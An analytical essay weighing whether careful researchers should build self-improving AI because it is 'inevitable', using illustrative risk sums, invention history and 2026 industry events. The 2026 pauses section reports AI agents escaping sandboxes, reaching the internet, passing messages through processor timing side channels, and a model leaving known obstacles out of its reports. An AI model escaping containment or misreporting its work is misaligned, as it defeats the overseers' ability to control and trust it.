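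The excuse also comes up in business ethics, where the philosopher Kavka, taking the idea from Thomas Hobbes, argues that competitors' wrongdoing can sometimes make it permissible to break a moral rule if keeping it would put you at an unfair disadvantage. He thinks the conditions for this are quite restricted. Clune isn't using this excuse, but a company could easily end up using it. It might enter the field because it is more careful than its rivals, then drop some of its care because they aren't careful, which would remove its reason for entering.

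The chemical weapons case may not clearly support even people who count only consequences. In *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, Schummer (2018) concludes from the history of poison gas since the First World War that chemical weapons research is wrong on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds.

The 2017 working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* tested when people use the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Participants didn't use it when a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could have done so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect. AI researchers have no settled norm on whether building self-improving AI is wrong, so you might expect them to find the excuse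 tempting. But the experiments tested selfish choices in a laboratory, and a tempting argument can still be correct.

The advocates' Premise 6, that the technology will go better if careful people work on it, also requires them to judge how careful they are. An Oxford Uehiro Centre post replying to MacAskill notes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while harm they share with others feels lighter and less personal. The post doesn't measure this tendency, but the tendency fits this case uncomfortably well. The founders of AI companies can't all be more careful than the average founder, though each can sincerely believe that they are.

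### An illustrative sum

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

The better-us argument in its strongest form assumes the technology is certain to be built. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if others build it first and 10% if you do, and you have a 10% chance of being first if you join. The risk is 20% if you stay out and 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% if you join. Joining cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which would be an enormous achievement for one person if the disaster were bad enough.

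Now suppose that your entry makes the others slightly more dangerous, for instance because they cut safety work to stay ahead of you. If it adds two points to their risk, the total is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 10% = 20.8%, and you have made things worse while being twice as safe as everyone else. The break-even is about 1.1 points. In general, write *a* for the risk if others are first, *b* for the risk if you are, *p* for your chance of being first and *d* for what you add to the others' risk. Joining lowers the total only if

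p(a − b) > (1 − p)d.

Joining does good only if you win, which here happens one time in ten. The harm counts the other nine times, so a small effect on the others is enough to cancel the benefit. A likely winner has a much better case for joining. If you have a 50% chance of being first, joining saves five points, and the break-even rises to ten.

Working faster can raise your chance of winning, but it may also make your work less safe. If you double your chance of being first to 20% and your own risk goes up to 15%, the total risk is still 19%, so the extra speed hasn't reduced it. The total also depends on whom you beat. If your 10% chance of winning is taken entirely from an equally careful developer, the total stays at 20%.

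The argument also depends on how certain it is that someone will build the technology. Suppose the chance is 90% if you stay out and 95% if you join, and the risk if it is built is 20% without you and 19% with you. Staying out gives an overall risk of 0.9 × 20% = 18%, while joining gives 0.95 × 19% = 18.05%, which is slightly worse. Many people would call a 90% chance "inevitable", but the argument can fail when the chance is below 100%.

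| Illustrative case | Risk if you stay out | Risk if you join |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be built, no effect on others | 20% | 19% |
| Certain to be built, you add two points to the others' risk | 20% | 20.8% |
| You work faster: 20% chance of being first, 15% risk if you are | 20% | 19% |
| You only displace an equally careful developer | 20% | 20% |
| Joining raises the chance of building from 90% to 95% | 18% | 18.05% |

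### Adding the benefits

The sum counts only disasters, and an advocate would rightly complain that leaving out the benefits rigs it in favor of staying at home.

In the last case in the table, adding the benefits changes the answer. If you stay out, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If you join, it is 0.95 × 81% = 76.95%. Joining raises the chance of a good outcome by almost five percentage points and the chance of disaster by 0.05 points. Joining is therefore worth it unless the disaster is more than 99 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Some people do think a catastrophe that ends humanity is that much worse, but the advocates clearly don't.

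But only about one of those five points comes from making the technology safer. The other four or so come from making it more likely to exist, and they disappear if it is certain to be built. In the case where you add two points to the others' risk, counting the benefits doesn't help, because a good outcome also becomes less likely.

If humanity is going to make self-improving AI whatever Clune does, it is also going to get the cures for leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease whatever he does. He can't credit those cures to his joining, for the same reason that he doesn't have to accept all the blame for the risks. He could claim that the cures will come sooner, or that more people will share in them. Getting them sooner is a real benefit, since people die of these diseases every day, but it is a reason to speed up, and speeding up may make other builders more dangerous. In his closing paragraph,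 Clune gives both inevitability and the size of the benefits as reasons for joining. But the more certain it is that someone will build the AI anyway, the less the benefits add to the case for joining.

### Is building the best thing a careful researcher can do?

So far the comparison has been between joining and doing nothing, but anyone able to found an AI company has other options. The argument therefore also needs the premise that building the technology is the best use of a careful researcher's time, which Clune doesn't defend. If joining would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but the same person could cut it to 18% in some other way, joining is the wrong choice.

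**Safety research without building** could reduce the risk by as much. A testing method that every developer adopted, and that cut each one's risk by a twentieth, would also lower the total from 20% to 19%. It would work no matter who came first, and it wouldn't add a competitor for the others to race against. Rainbow Teaming, which Socher says all the major laboratories now use, shows that a safety tool can spread this widely, though nobody has shown that it cuts the risk of disaster by any particular amount. Clune has done such work at the University of British Columbia, and in 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gave him computing resources worth about 423,000 Canadian dollars for safety research.

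The drawback of doing this work at a university is that there is less money. The grants on Clune's curriculum vitae total about 8.4 million Canadian dollars over his career, including donated hardware, while Recursive started with about 650 million US dollars. If safety research needs the largest models and a lot of computing, a university may not be able to do it. This is one of the better arguments for a company, but investors gave Recursive the money to build self-improving AI, and the argument works only to the extent that Recursive spends some of it on safety.

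**Publishing warnings** takes little effort, and a researcher can combine it with almost any other option. Clune has done it several times since 2019. Warnings alone rarely stop anybody, and in his 2019 paper he also invited others to pursue the research he was warning about.

**Advising governments** could do more, because a law applies to every developer in the country, including those who would otherwise have built it first. In 2023 Clune spoke privately with Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, about how to regulate AI, and commented on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and on Canadian plans for safety regulation. He chaired the AI trust and safety committee of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, in 2024 and 2025. He also lists himself as a current member of a group advising the Canadian government on AI risks. Governments may ignore their advisers. An adviser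 who co-owns an AI company knows more about the technology than most, but has a financial interest in what the rules say.

In 2025 and 2026 he was also a scientific adviser to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. This was a way of helping people who were trying to build something different. He co-founded Recursive in January 2026.

Refusing can have what Glover calls side effects, even if someone else will do the work anyway. A well-known researcher who publicly declined to build self-improving AI would make the work a bit less respectable and could campaign for limits on it with a clear conscience. For an unknown graduate student, these effects would be close to nothing. Refusing also has a real drawback, because the field would lose a careful researcher.

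**Joining on stated conditions** keeps some of the advantages of both. A researcher could say in advance what would make them stop or resign. MacAskill suggests something similar for people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away and may lose their ideals among rich colleagues. They can announce their intentions so publicly that changing their minds would be deeply embarrassing, or bind themselves with a legal deed. A company could similarly promise to pause under certain circumstances, and the value of that promise would depend on how hard it was to break.

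Clune's reply is that the field needs people who care about safety. I take this seriously.

If every careful researcher refuses, only people who never worried will remain, and the 20% in the sum will go up. People who build these systems will also probably notice failures sooner than critics who know the methods only from published papers.

But this is a reason for careful people to work in the field, and Clune was already doing that. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, advised DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and published on open-ended algorithms throughout. A careful person who takes a job at an existing laboratory fills a place that someone less careful might have had, as George would have done, and doesn't add a competitor. But an employee or adviser usually can't decide to delay a release or stop an experiment. A founder has a better chance of doing so, which is probably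 the best reason to start a company rather than join one. That reason is weaker if investors can overrule the founder when caution becomes expensive.

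## Is self-improving AI inevitable?

The case for joining depends on somebody else building self-improving AI if careful researchers don't. In his 2026 essay, Clune says he believes the technology is "going to be invented one way or another", which could mean at least three things.

People might build self-improving AI *some day*, possibly centuries from now. They might build it *soon*, while today's researchers are still working. Or they might build it *whatever anyone decides*, so that no refusal, law or treaty would prevent it. Neither of the last two possibilities implies the other. Halley's comet will return in 2061 whatever anyone decides, but that isn't soon, and a studio can still cancel a film that is due out next month.

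In 2019 Clune advised people to know the risks and organise to reduce them. That advice requires only a reasonable probability that someone will build self-improving AI some day. His historical premise also concerns timing, since it holds that humanity invents powerful technologies soon after becoming able to. But nobody knows when self-improving AI will become possible.

The better-us argument supports joining now only if the technology is coming soon and would come whether or not the researcher joins. A researcher who expects it in 2150 can't be the first to build it, and would do better to train students. A newcomer who makes the technology more likely to exist may add more danger than their care removes.

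*Whatever anyone decides* is ambiguous. It can mean that no single person or company could prevent the technology by refusing to build it, or that all the companies and governments together couldn't prevent it even by agreeing not to build it. Clune needs only the first claim to show that his own refusal would change little. But the first claim leaves open the possibility that governments could prevent it together, in which case a careful researcher could spend the next ten years working towards that agreement.

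### When several people invent the same thing

The best general evidence for inevitability is that separate inventors often come up with the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas explain this by arguing that inventors make new things out of existing ones, so once boats and steam engines are common, many people can think of a steamboat.

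The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one scientist makes them independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton argued that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because other scientists dropped the work when they learned that somebody had beaten them. Even the physicist Lord Kelvin found at least 32 times that someone else had also made one of his discoveries.

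Two years later the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone would produce much the same numbers. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. If each possible discovery attracts λ discoverers on average, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 1, a thousand possible discoveries would include 184 with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four, which is close to Merton's counts. They would also include 368 that nobody makes.

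In this model, one person hardly matters. If one of the thousand men stays at home, λ falls from 1 to 0.999, and the chance that nobody picks a given apple rises from 36.79% to 36.82%. If they all agree to leave that apple alone, the chance rises to 100%. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a technology doesn't depend on any one inventor, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when inventors decide together not to invent something, because Newton and Leibniz had made no such agreement.

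The model treats everyone as equally able, which Merton did not. He thought other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them and more time. This fits Clune's position quite well, because a leading researcher would then affect whether a discovery comes *soon* much more than whether it comes *some day*.

Discoveries described as "the same thing" can also differ considerably. Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen men credited with discovering the conservation of energy and concluded that they had said rather different things. A rival's self-improving AI might similarly differ from Recursive's. Clune must believe this too, since he hopes to make a safer version.

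### Who is trying now

If several organisations are working towards the same goal, any one of them matters less. To test whether Clune needed to join, we have to leave Recursive out of the count, because starting it is the decision in question.

That leaves at least three large companies. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks. Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, and Anthropic hasn't said how close it is to full automation.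 At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey of the field.

The percentages measure different things, and the companies chose what to report. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found models improving about twice as fast as a year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully verify the findings.

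By November OpenAI was releasing such abilities to customers. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant roughly that the model was worth as much to each researcher as a very good mid-career engineering assistant, which is far short of running the research alone.

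No AI system carries out the full cycle of improving itself without people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Huxiu's survey, which covers work up to 21 November, counts something as recursive self-improvement only if the changes last and the improved system takes part in the next round. Many agents now meet a weak version of this definition by rewriting their own tools and instructions. One of them, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing its underlying model.

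Changes to the model itself are rarer. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion adjustable weights edited its own weights and kept improving for eight rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Smaller models gained nothing from the method or got worse. Cost is another obstacle. In one study that Huxiu describes, checking whether the changes had worked took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost. A system that spends most of its budget checking its changes may still improve, but it isn't the runaway process that worried Clune in 2019.

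Public forecasts also fall short of certainty. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of a system that can train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). Those odds are high for something so consequential, but they leave about a 40% chance that no such system will exist by 2029.

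Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, goes further than Clark. It says that every frontier lab (the companies with the most capable models) has publicly made AI agents that build their successors a milestone, and that the debate should be about how this automation will happen rather than whether. That is a reasonable forecast for the partial automation that the companies already report, but it is weaker as an argument for inevitability because companies can change their roadmaps.

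These organisations aren't independent in Merton's sense either, because they hire from each other and read each other's papers. Recursive's founders include people from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its investors include Alphabet's venture arm and Nvidia, which sells chips to the rest of the field. If one of them builds self-improving AI, the others will probably be close behind, but a shared scare or rule could also slow several of them at once.

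Still, Clune's narrow claim is well supported. OpenAI would still have its 2028 target if he had stayed at his university. He tries to use history to settle the separate question of whether people could stop all of the companies.

### Technologies that people held back from

The atomic bomb fits Clune's historical premise well, since the United States tested one less than seven years after the discovery of fission. But inventions that nobody made are hard to remember, so his failure to think of exceptions is weak evidence. We can check several cases from biology.

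**Recombinant DNA.** By 1974 many molecular biology laboratories could cheaply join genes from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed an experiment that might have put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into gut bacteria. That July he and ten colleagues, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or put DNA from animal viruses into them.

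The pause was voluntary, but as far as anyone knows everybody complied. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger, though a few kinds of experiment stayed off limits for longer. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the next year. Most of the scientists had always meant to go ahead with the experiments and had stopped to work out how to do them.

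**Human cloning.** The announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 made a cloned person imaginable. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in people would mean many miscarriages and probably some badly ill babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, so a well-equipped laboratory with enough egg donors might manage to clone a human if it ignored the ethical objections. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. Several people have claimed to have done it, but none has produced proof. Almost thirty years is a long time for a technology within reach to go unused, but cloning a person doesn't cure anything, and few people want it.

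The gene-editing tool CRISPR became available in 2012, and soon many fertility clinics could in principle have used it on an embryo. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to do so until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Laws against it were patchy, so restraint depended mostly on this norm. The norm failed in 2018, when He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos.

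He Jiankui told some foreign scientists about his plans to create gene-edited babies, and they didn't stop him. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a crime under its criminal code. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy already under way. That year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos too. No further births had come to light by the end of 2025, but by then American start-ups were raising money for research on edited embryos.

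Of the civilian cases, this one best supports Clune's argument, because one person was enough to break a norm that almost everyone else accepted. It also weakens his argument, since a prison sentence seems to have been a better deterrent than a statement.

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the ban has lasted for over fifty years. His advisers thought that such weapons added little for a country with nuclear bombs and could give smaller states a cheap way to kill millions. A treaty banning them came into force in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and used the new genetic engineering. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

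In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, cells built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Such cells might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could eat them. The scientists thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. Only a few well-funded laboratories could try, and two years is too short to tell how long researchers' restraint will last.

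One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. Much like Clune in 2019, she had come to think her own line of research was dangerous, but unlike him, she gave it up. She probably gave up less than he would have. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but nobody needs a living mirror bacterium to produce them, whereas Clune thinks self-improving AI could cure all diseases.

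The resemblance to AI varies a good deal from case to case.

| | Cost of going ahead | Secrecy | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low, within reach of one laboratory | Easy to hide | Some, as the Soviet programme found |
| Human cloning | Moderate, with many egg donors | Hard to hide for long if the clone is to be famous | Almost none |
| Edited babies | Low, within reach of one clinic | Easy to hide until somebody boasts | Almost none |
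| Biological weapons | Moderate for a state | Easy to hide for years | High in the view of some governments |
| Mirror bacteria | High, with years of research | Fairly easy to hide | Doubtful, since they could harm the attacker |
| Self-improving AI | Low for agents that rewrite their own tools, very high for training the largest models | Methods easy to hide, big data centres hard to hide | High |

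As far as anyone has shown, restraint has held for human cloning, which hardly anybody wants. It failed worst for biological weapons, which the Soviet government wanted very much. Self-improving AI is closer to the weapons in how much people want it, and it also has enormous commercial value. This is the strongest historical argument for Clune's position. It is better than his own argument from the general record of invention because it explains why restraint fails.

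But the cost column supports his critics. An anthrax plant can look like a vaccine factory, but training the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could find more easily. So a treaty on the most expensive kind of AI might be easier to enforce than the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. A ban that also covered the cheap kind would be much harder to enforce because, as with gene editing, a single laboratory could break the rules.

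Clune's generalisation is therefore too strong. People have held back from things they could do, sometimes for decades, and a few hundred scientists once did so within weeks of receiving a letter. But there is no clear case on record of rival governments giving up something that was easy to hide and that they believed would decide which of them was stronger.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, also expects the difficulty to lie in what people want. He thinks there might be ways to reverse course even after AI becomes self-improving, but that people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that are hard to refuse. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* he says that anyone with a firm timetable seems to him "deluded or selling something". If he's right about reversing course, it is wrong to say that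 the technology will continue *whatever anyone decides*, because people could stop it and would decide not to.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, after their systems did things they weren't supposed to do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. The following month, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

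The best-documented pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its own restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one test, agents meant to be isolated passed messages through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

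OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, tightened its monitoring and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. One important change, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, is that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. The episode looks like a smaller Asilomar, with a short halt, a search for the dangers and a return to work under stricter containment. Unlike Berg's letter, which covered every laboratory in the world, OpenAI's decision covered only its own work.

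OpenAI also withheld a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's High threshold for self-improvement. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the safety document that thezvi quotes. The delay brought better safeguards around the model but doesn't seem to have fully fixed one of the faults that prompted it.

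These pauses count against the fatalistic version of the inevitability claim. A company in close competition with Anthropic voluntarily stopped its most important work for 11 days and delayed a flagship product by about two months, so it is wrong to say that nobody can affect the pace.

These pauses are poor evidence that anybody could stop the technology altogether. OpenAI paused to make training safe enough to resume, and it decided for itself when it had done so, while its rivals could carry on. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, a period that includes its own pause. A pause lasting years would give each company a much stronger reason to cheat or abandon it, because a company that waits falls further behind every month that a competitor keeps going.

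A joint pause would be better evidence, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to one, a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. A slowdown would only delay self-improving AI, and the companies that supported it kept building, but it is the kind of agreement that Berg and his colleagues obtained in 1974. Trump's opposition makes a binding American version unlikely for now, though a later government could change that policy.

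### If hardly anyone was working on it, why was it inevitable?

The evidence that most undermines *soon* comes from Clune's own 2019 paper. It claims that society is unlikely to pass over AI-generating algorithms if they prove the fastest path, but also that so few people work on them that a newcomer runs little risk of being scooped. These claims are in tension. In Price's model, a low risk of being scooped means that λ is small, so few other people are likely to make the same discovery in the same period. One person's decision matters most when λ is small.

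Clune also writes that nobody had tried to combine the three pillars of his programme, and that small teams could immediately start on algorithms that might produce general AI. He says there is little uncertainty that society is underinvesting and urges a substantial increase. He mentions further ideas for rewarding a system that invents its own training environments, but says he can't share them because he and his colleagues are investigating them. So he seems to have thought that what he published and what he kept back could affect who did which research, and when.

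If he was right that the field was tiny and that more money would speed it up, then its advocates affected the timing and can't also say it was beyond their control.

Clune has a good reply, which is that whether a technology arrives and when it arrives are different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds it, and that a recruitment drive raises this to 4%. The average wait falls from 50 years to 25. The chance that somebody builds it within 20 years rises from 33% to 56%, but the chance within 200 years barely changes, from 98% to almost 100%. Recruitment can therefore bring the technology much sooner even if it is almost certain to arrive eventually.

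Events since 2019 support part of the reply. The companies closest to automating AI research got there mainly by training ever larger language models, which is nearer to what Clune called the manual path, the one he expected to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He saw lack of computing power as the major drawback of his own path, and much of that power has since become available because companies bought it for language models. Some form of AI that helps to build AI would very probably exist today even if he had never written the paper.

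The evidence for inevitability is much thinner for open-ended, self-improving systems of the kind Clune wanted. His own group produced several of the best-known examples, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and other researchers have built on them. He also led a team at OpenAI and advised Google DeepMind, so those companies' interest isn't fully independent of his. We can't know what would have happened between 2019 and 2026 without him, and it would be unfair to credit or blame one paper for a change that so many people were working towards. But he asked for more people and money to go into a small field, and the field got them, so the burden of proof is on him to show that his advocacy made no difference.

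Anthropic behaves as if publication affects timing. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in METR's report by saying that disclosing exactly what drove the company's speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Commercial interest would be enough to explain the secrecy, but the concern about helping others go faster is also plausible, and it applies to any published plan for building self-improving AI.

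The reply also isn't enough to support Clune's argument. It defends only the claim that someone will build self-improving AI some day, but his reason for building it depends on someone else doing so soon. If the technology is certain only in the long run, safety researchers could use the years before it arrives to learn how such systems fail, and governments could use them to negotiate. The delay would harm patients, as Clune can fairly argue, but he could make the same argument about a technology that nobody else was going to build.

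## Can the prediction help to make itself true?

Clune's recruiting may have brought self-improving AI closer. The forecast he uses to recruit, that someone will build the technology anyway, could also bring it closer if enough people hear it and act on it.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton required the belief to be false at first, which is hard to establish for a technology that doesn't exist yet. A looser definition is more useful here, in which a prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people believe it and act on it.

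Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a belief makes itself true by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. He applies this test to Merton's main example. Merton thought that white Americans gave black Americans worse schools because they believed black Americans were less intelligent, and that the worse schools then produced worse results. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools.

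The same suspicion applies to self-improving AI. Many people want to build it for money, out of curiosity or for the cures it might lead to. If they decided to build it first and only later justified it with "someone will build it anyway", they would have made the same choice without that justification. The objection matters only if the forecast changes what some people do.

Biggs adds that a prophecy counts as self-fulfilling only if the people involved misread what happened. Depositors who lose their savings conclude that the rumour was right. Similarly, if somebody builds self-improving AI in 2030, Clune's forecast will look correct whether or not it helped. Biggs also mentions Marxists who reason, "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" The two halves seem to contradict each other, but he thinks the combination motivates people strongly because it both describes the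 future and recommends it. Clune's essay also combines a prediction with a recommendation.

### Who might act on it

The forecast makes refusing to work on self-improving AI seem pointless to a researcher who thinks it is dangerous, and Clune adds an invitation to the "best and brightest minds". But a similar belief can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence. It isn't clear which reaction is more common.

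Investors who expect self-improving AI to be built whatever happens only have to decide which company will own it. Biggs describes how belief can reinforce itself in an investment bubble. Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50% return in 45 days and paid the early ones with the later ones' money, so each payment made the promise look true. Seventeen people had invested through his agent by January 1920, and about 20,000 invested that July.

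Ponzi's investors could produce only the appearance of a business, but an AI company can spend its investors' money on chips and researchers, so Recursive's investors might produce self-improving AI. They would probably have invested less if they had expected governments to ban the product. That is a guess about their motives, though, and the ordinary hope of profit would explain the investment just as well.

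There is better evidence about lawmakers, at least of what they said. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that AI's inevitability was one of three recurring themes. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Some experts, including two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had asked for a pause in AI development. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, replied, "I don't think it's going to happen."

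Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on slowing the technology, but the transcript doesn't quite show that. Blumenthal's stated reason was that companies were in a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers around, which was a fair description of 2023, and a senator who knows he lacks the votes may call something impossible to save time. Leach makes a stronger point about the industry's witnesses, who maintained both that nothing could stop the technology and that heavy regulation would stall it.

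An industry witness could reconcile the two by saying that American rules would stall only American companies, while China carried on. This has become a standard argument against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing on winning the AI race that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style rules. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, finds that the race story is used in debates about monopolies, data privacy and state support for large-scale AI. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" was an open secret in Washington.

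### Does the message change minds?

A politician's use of an argument doesn't prove that it persuaded anyone. A clean test would tell a randomly chosen group that AI is inevitable or that countries are racing to build it, tell a second group nothing, and compare the two groups' support for regulation. I know of no such experiment from 2024 to 2026, though one may exist.

The closest study is an older survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which appeared in 2019. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a short news article as well. One version urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking to make a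 similar warning with an appeal to common humanity.

Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Since everyone had already read that a race was beginning, the experiment can't show how hearing about a race affects people. Its questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, not about regulating companies. The results do suggest that people who accept that there is a race can still be discouraged from competing in it.

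In three more recent experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harm, or a benefit. Readers stayed much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments did not test claims of inevitability.

Polls that ask everyone the same question can't show what a message changes, but they show where opinion stands after years of such talk. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Yet according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead. Daniel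 Colson, whose AI Policy Institute polls American voters, told TIME that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but overwhelmingly want guardrails. So people can believe that AI is coming and still want the government to regulate it.

People may be more willing to support restraint than to believe it will happen. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause, but about half expected fast development with minimal safeguards. The institute campaigns for a pause. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a related worry from focus groups held in July and August 2026. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported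 a binding international agreement, so they seem to have objected to the United States holding back alone rather than to holding back at all.

### Two companies and a rumour

The forecast can also influence whether a rival holds back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race for AI dominance between the United States and China began as a fiction, which people in the West promoted much more than people in China, and that the actual race is mostly among American companies. It also quotes a report that officials around President Biden privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China isn't obviously racing, but may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Biggs describes a smaller example of this effect, in which police attack a crowd because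 they expect violence, and the crowd fights back.

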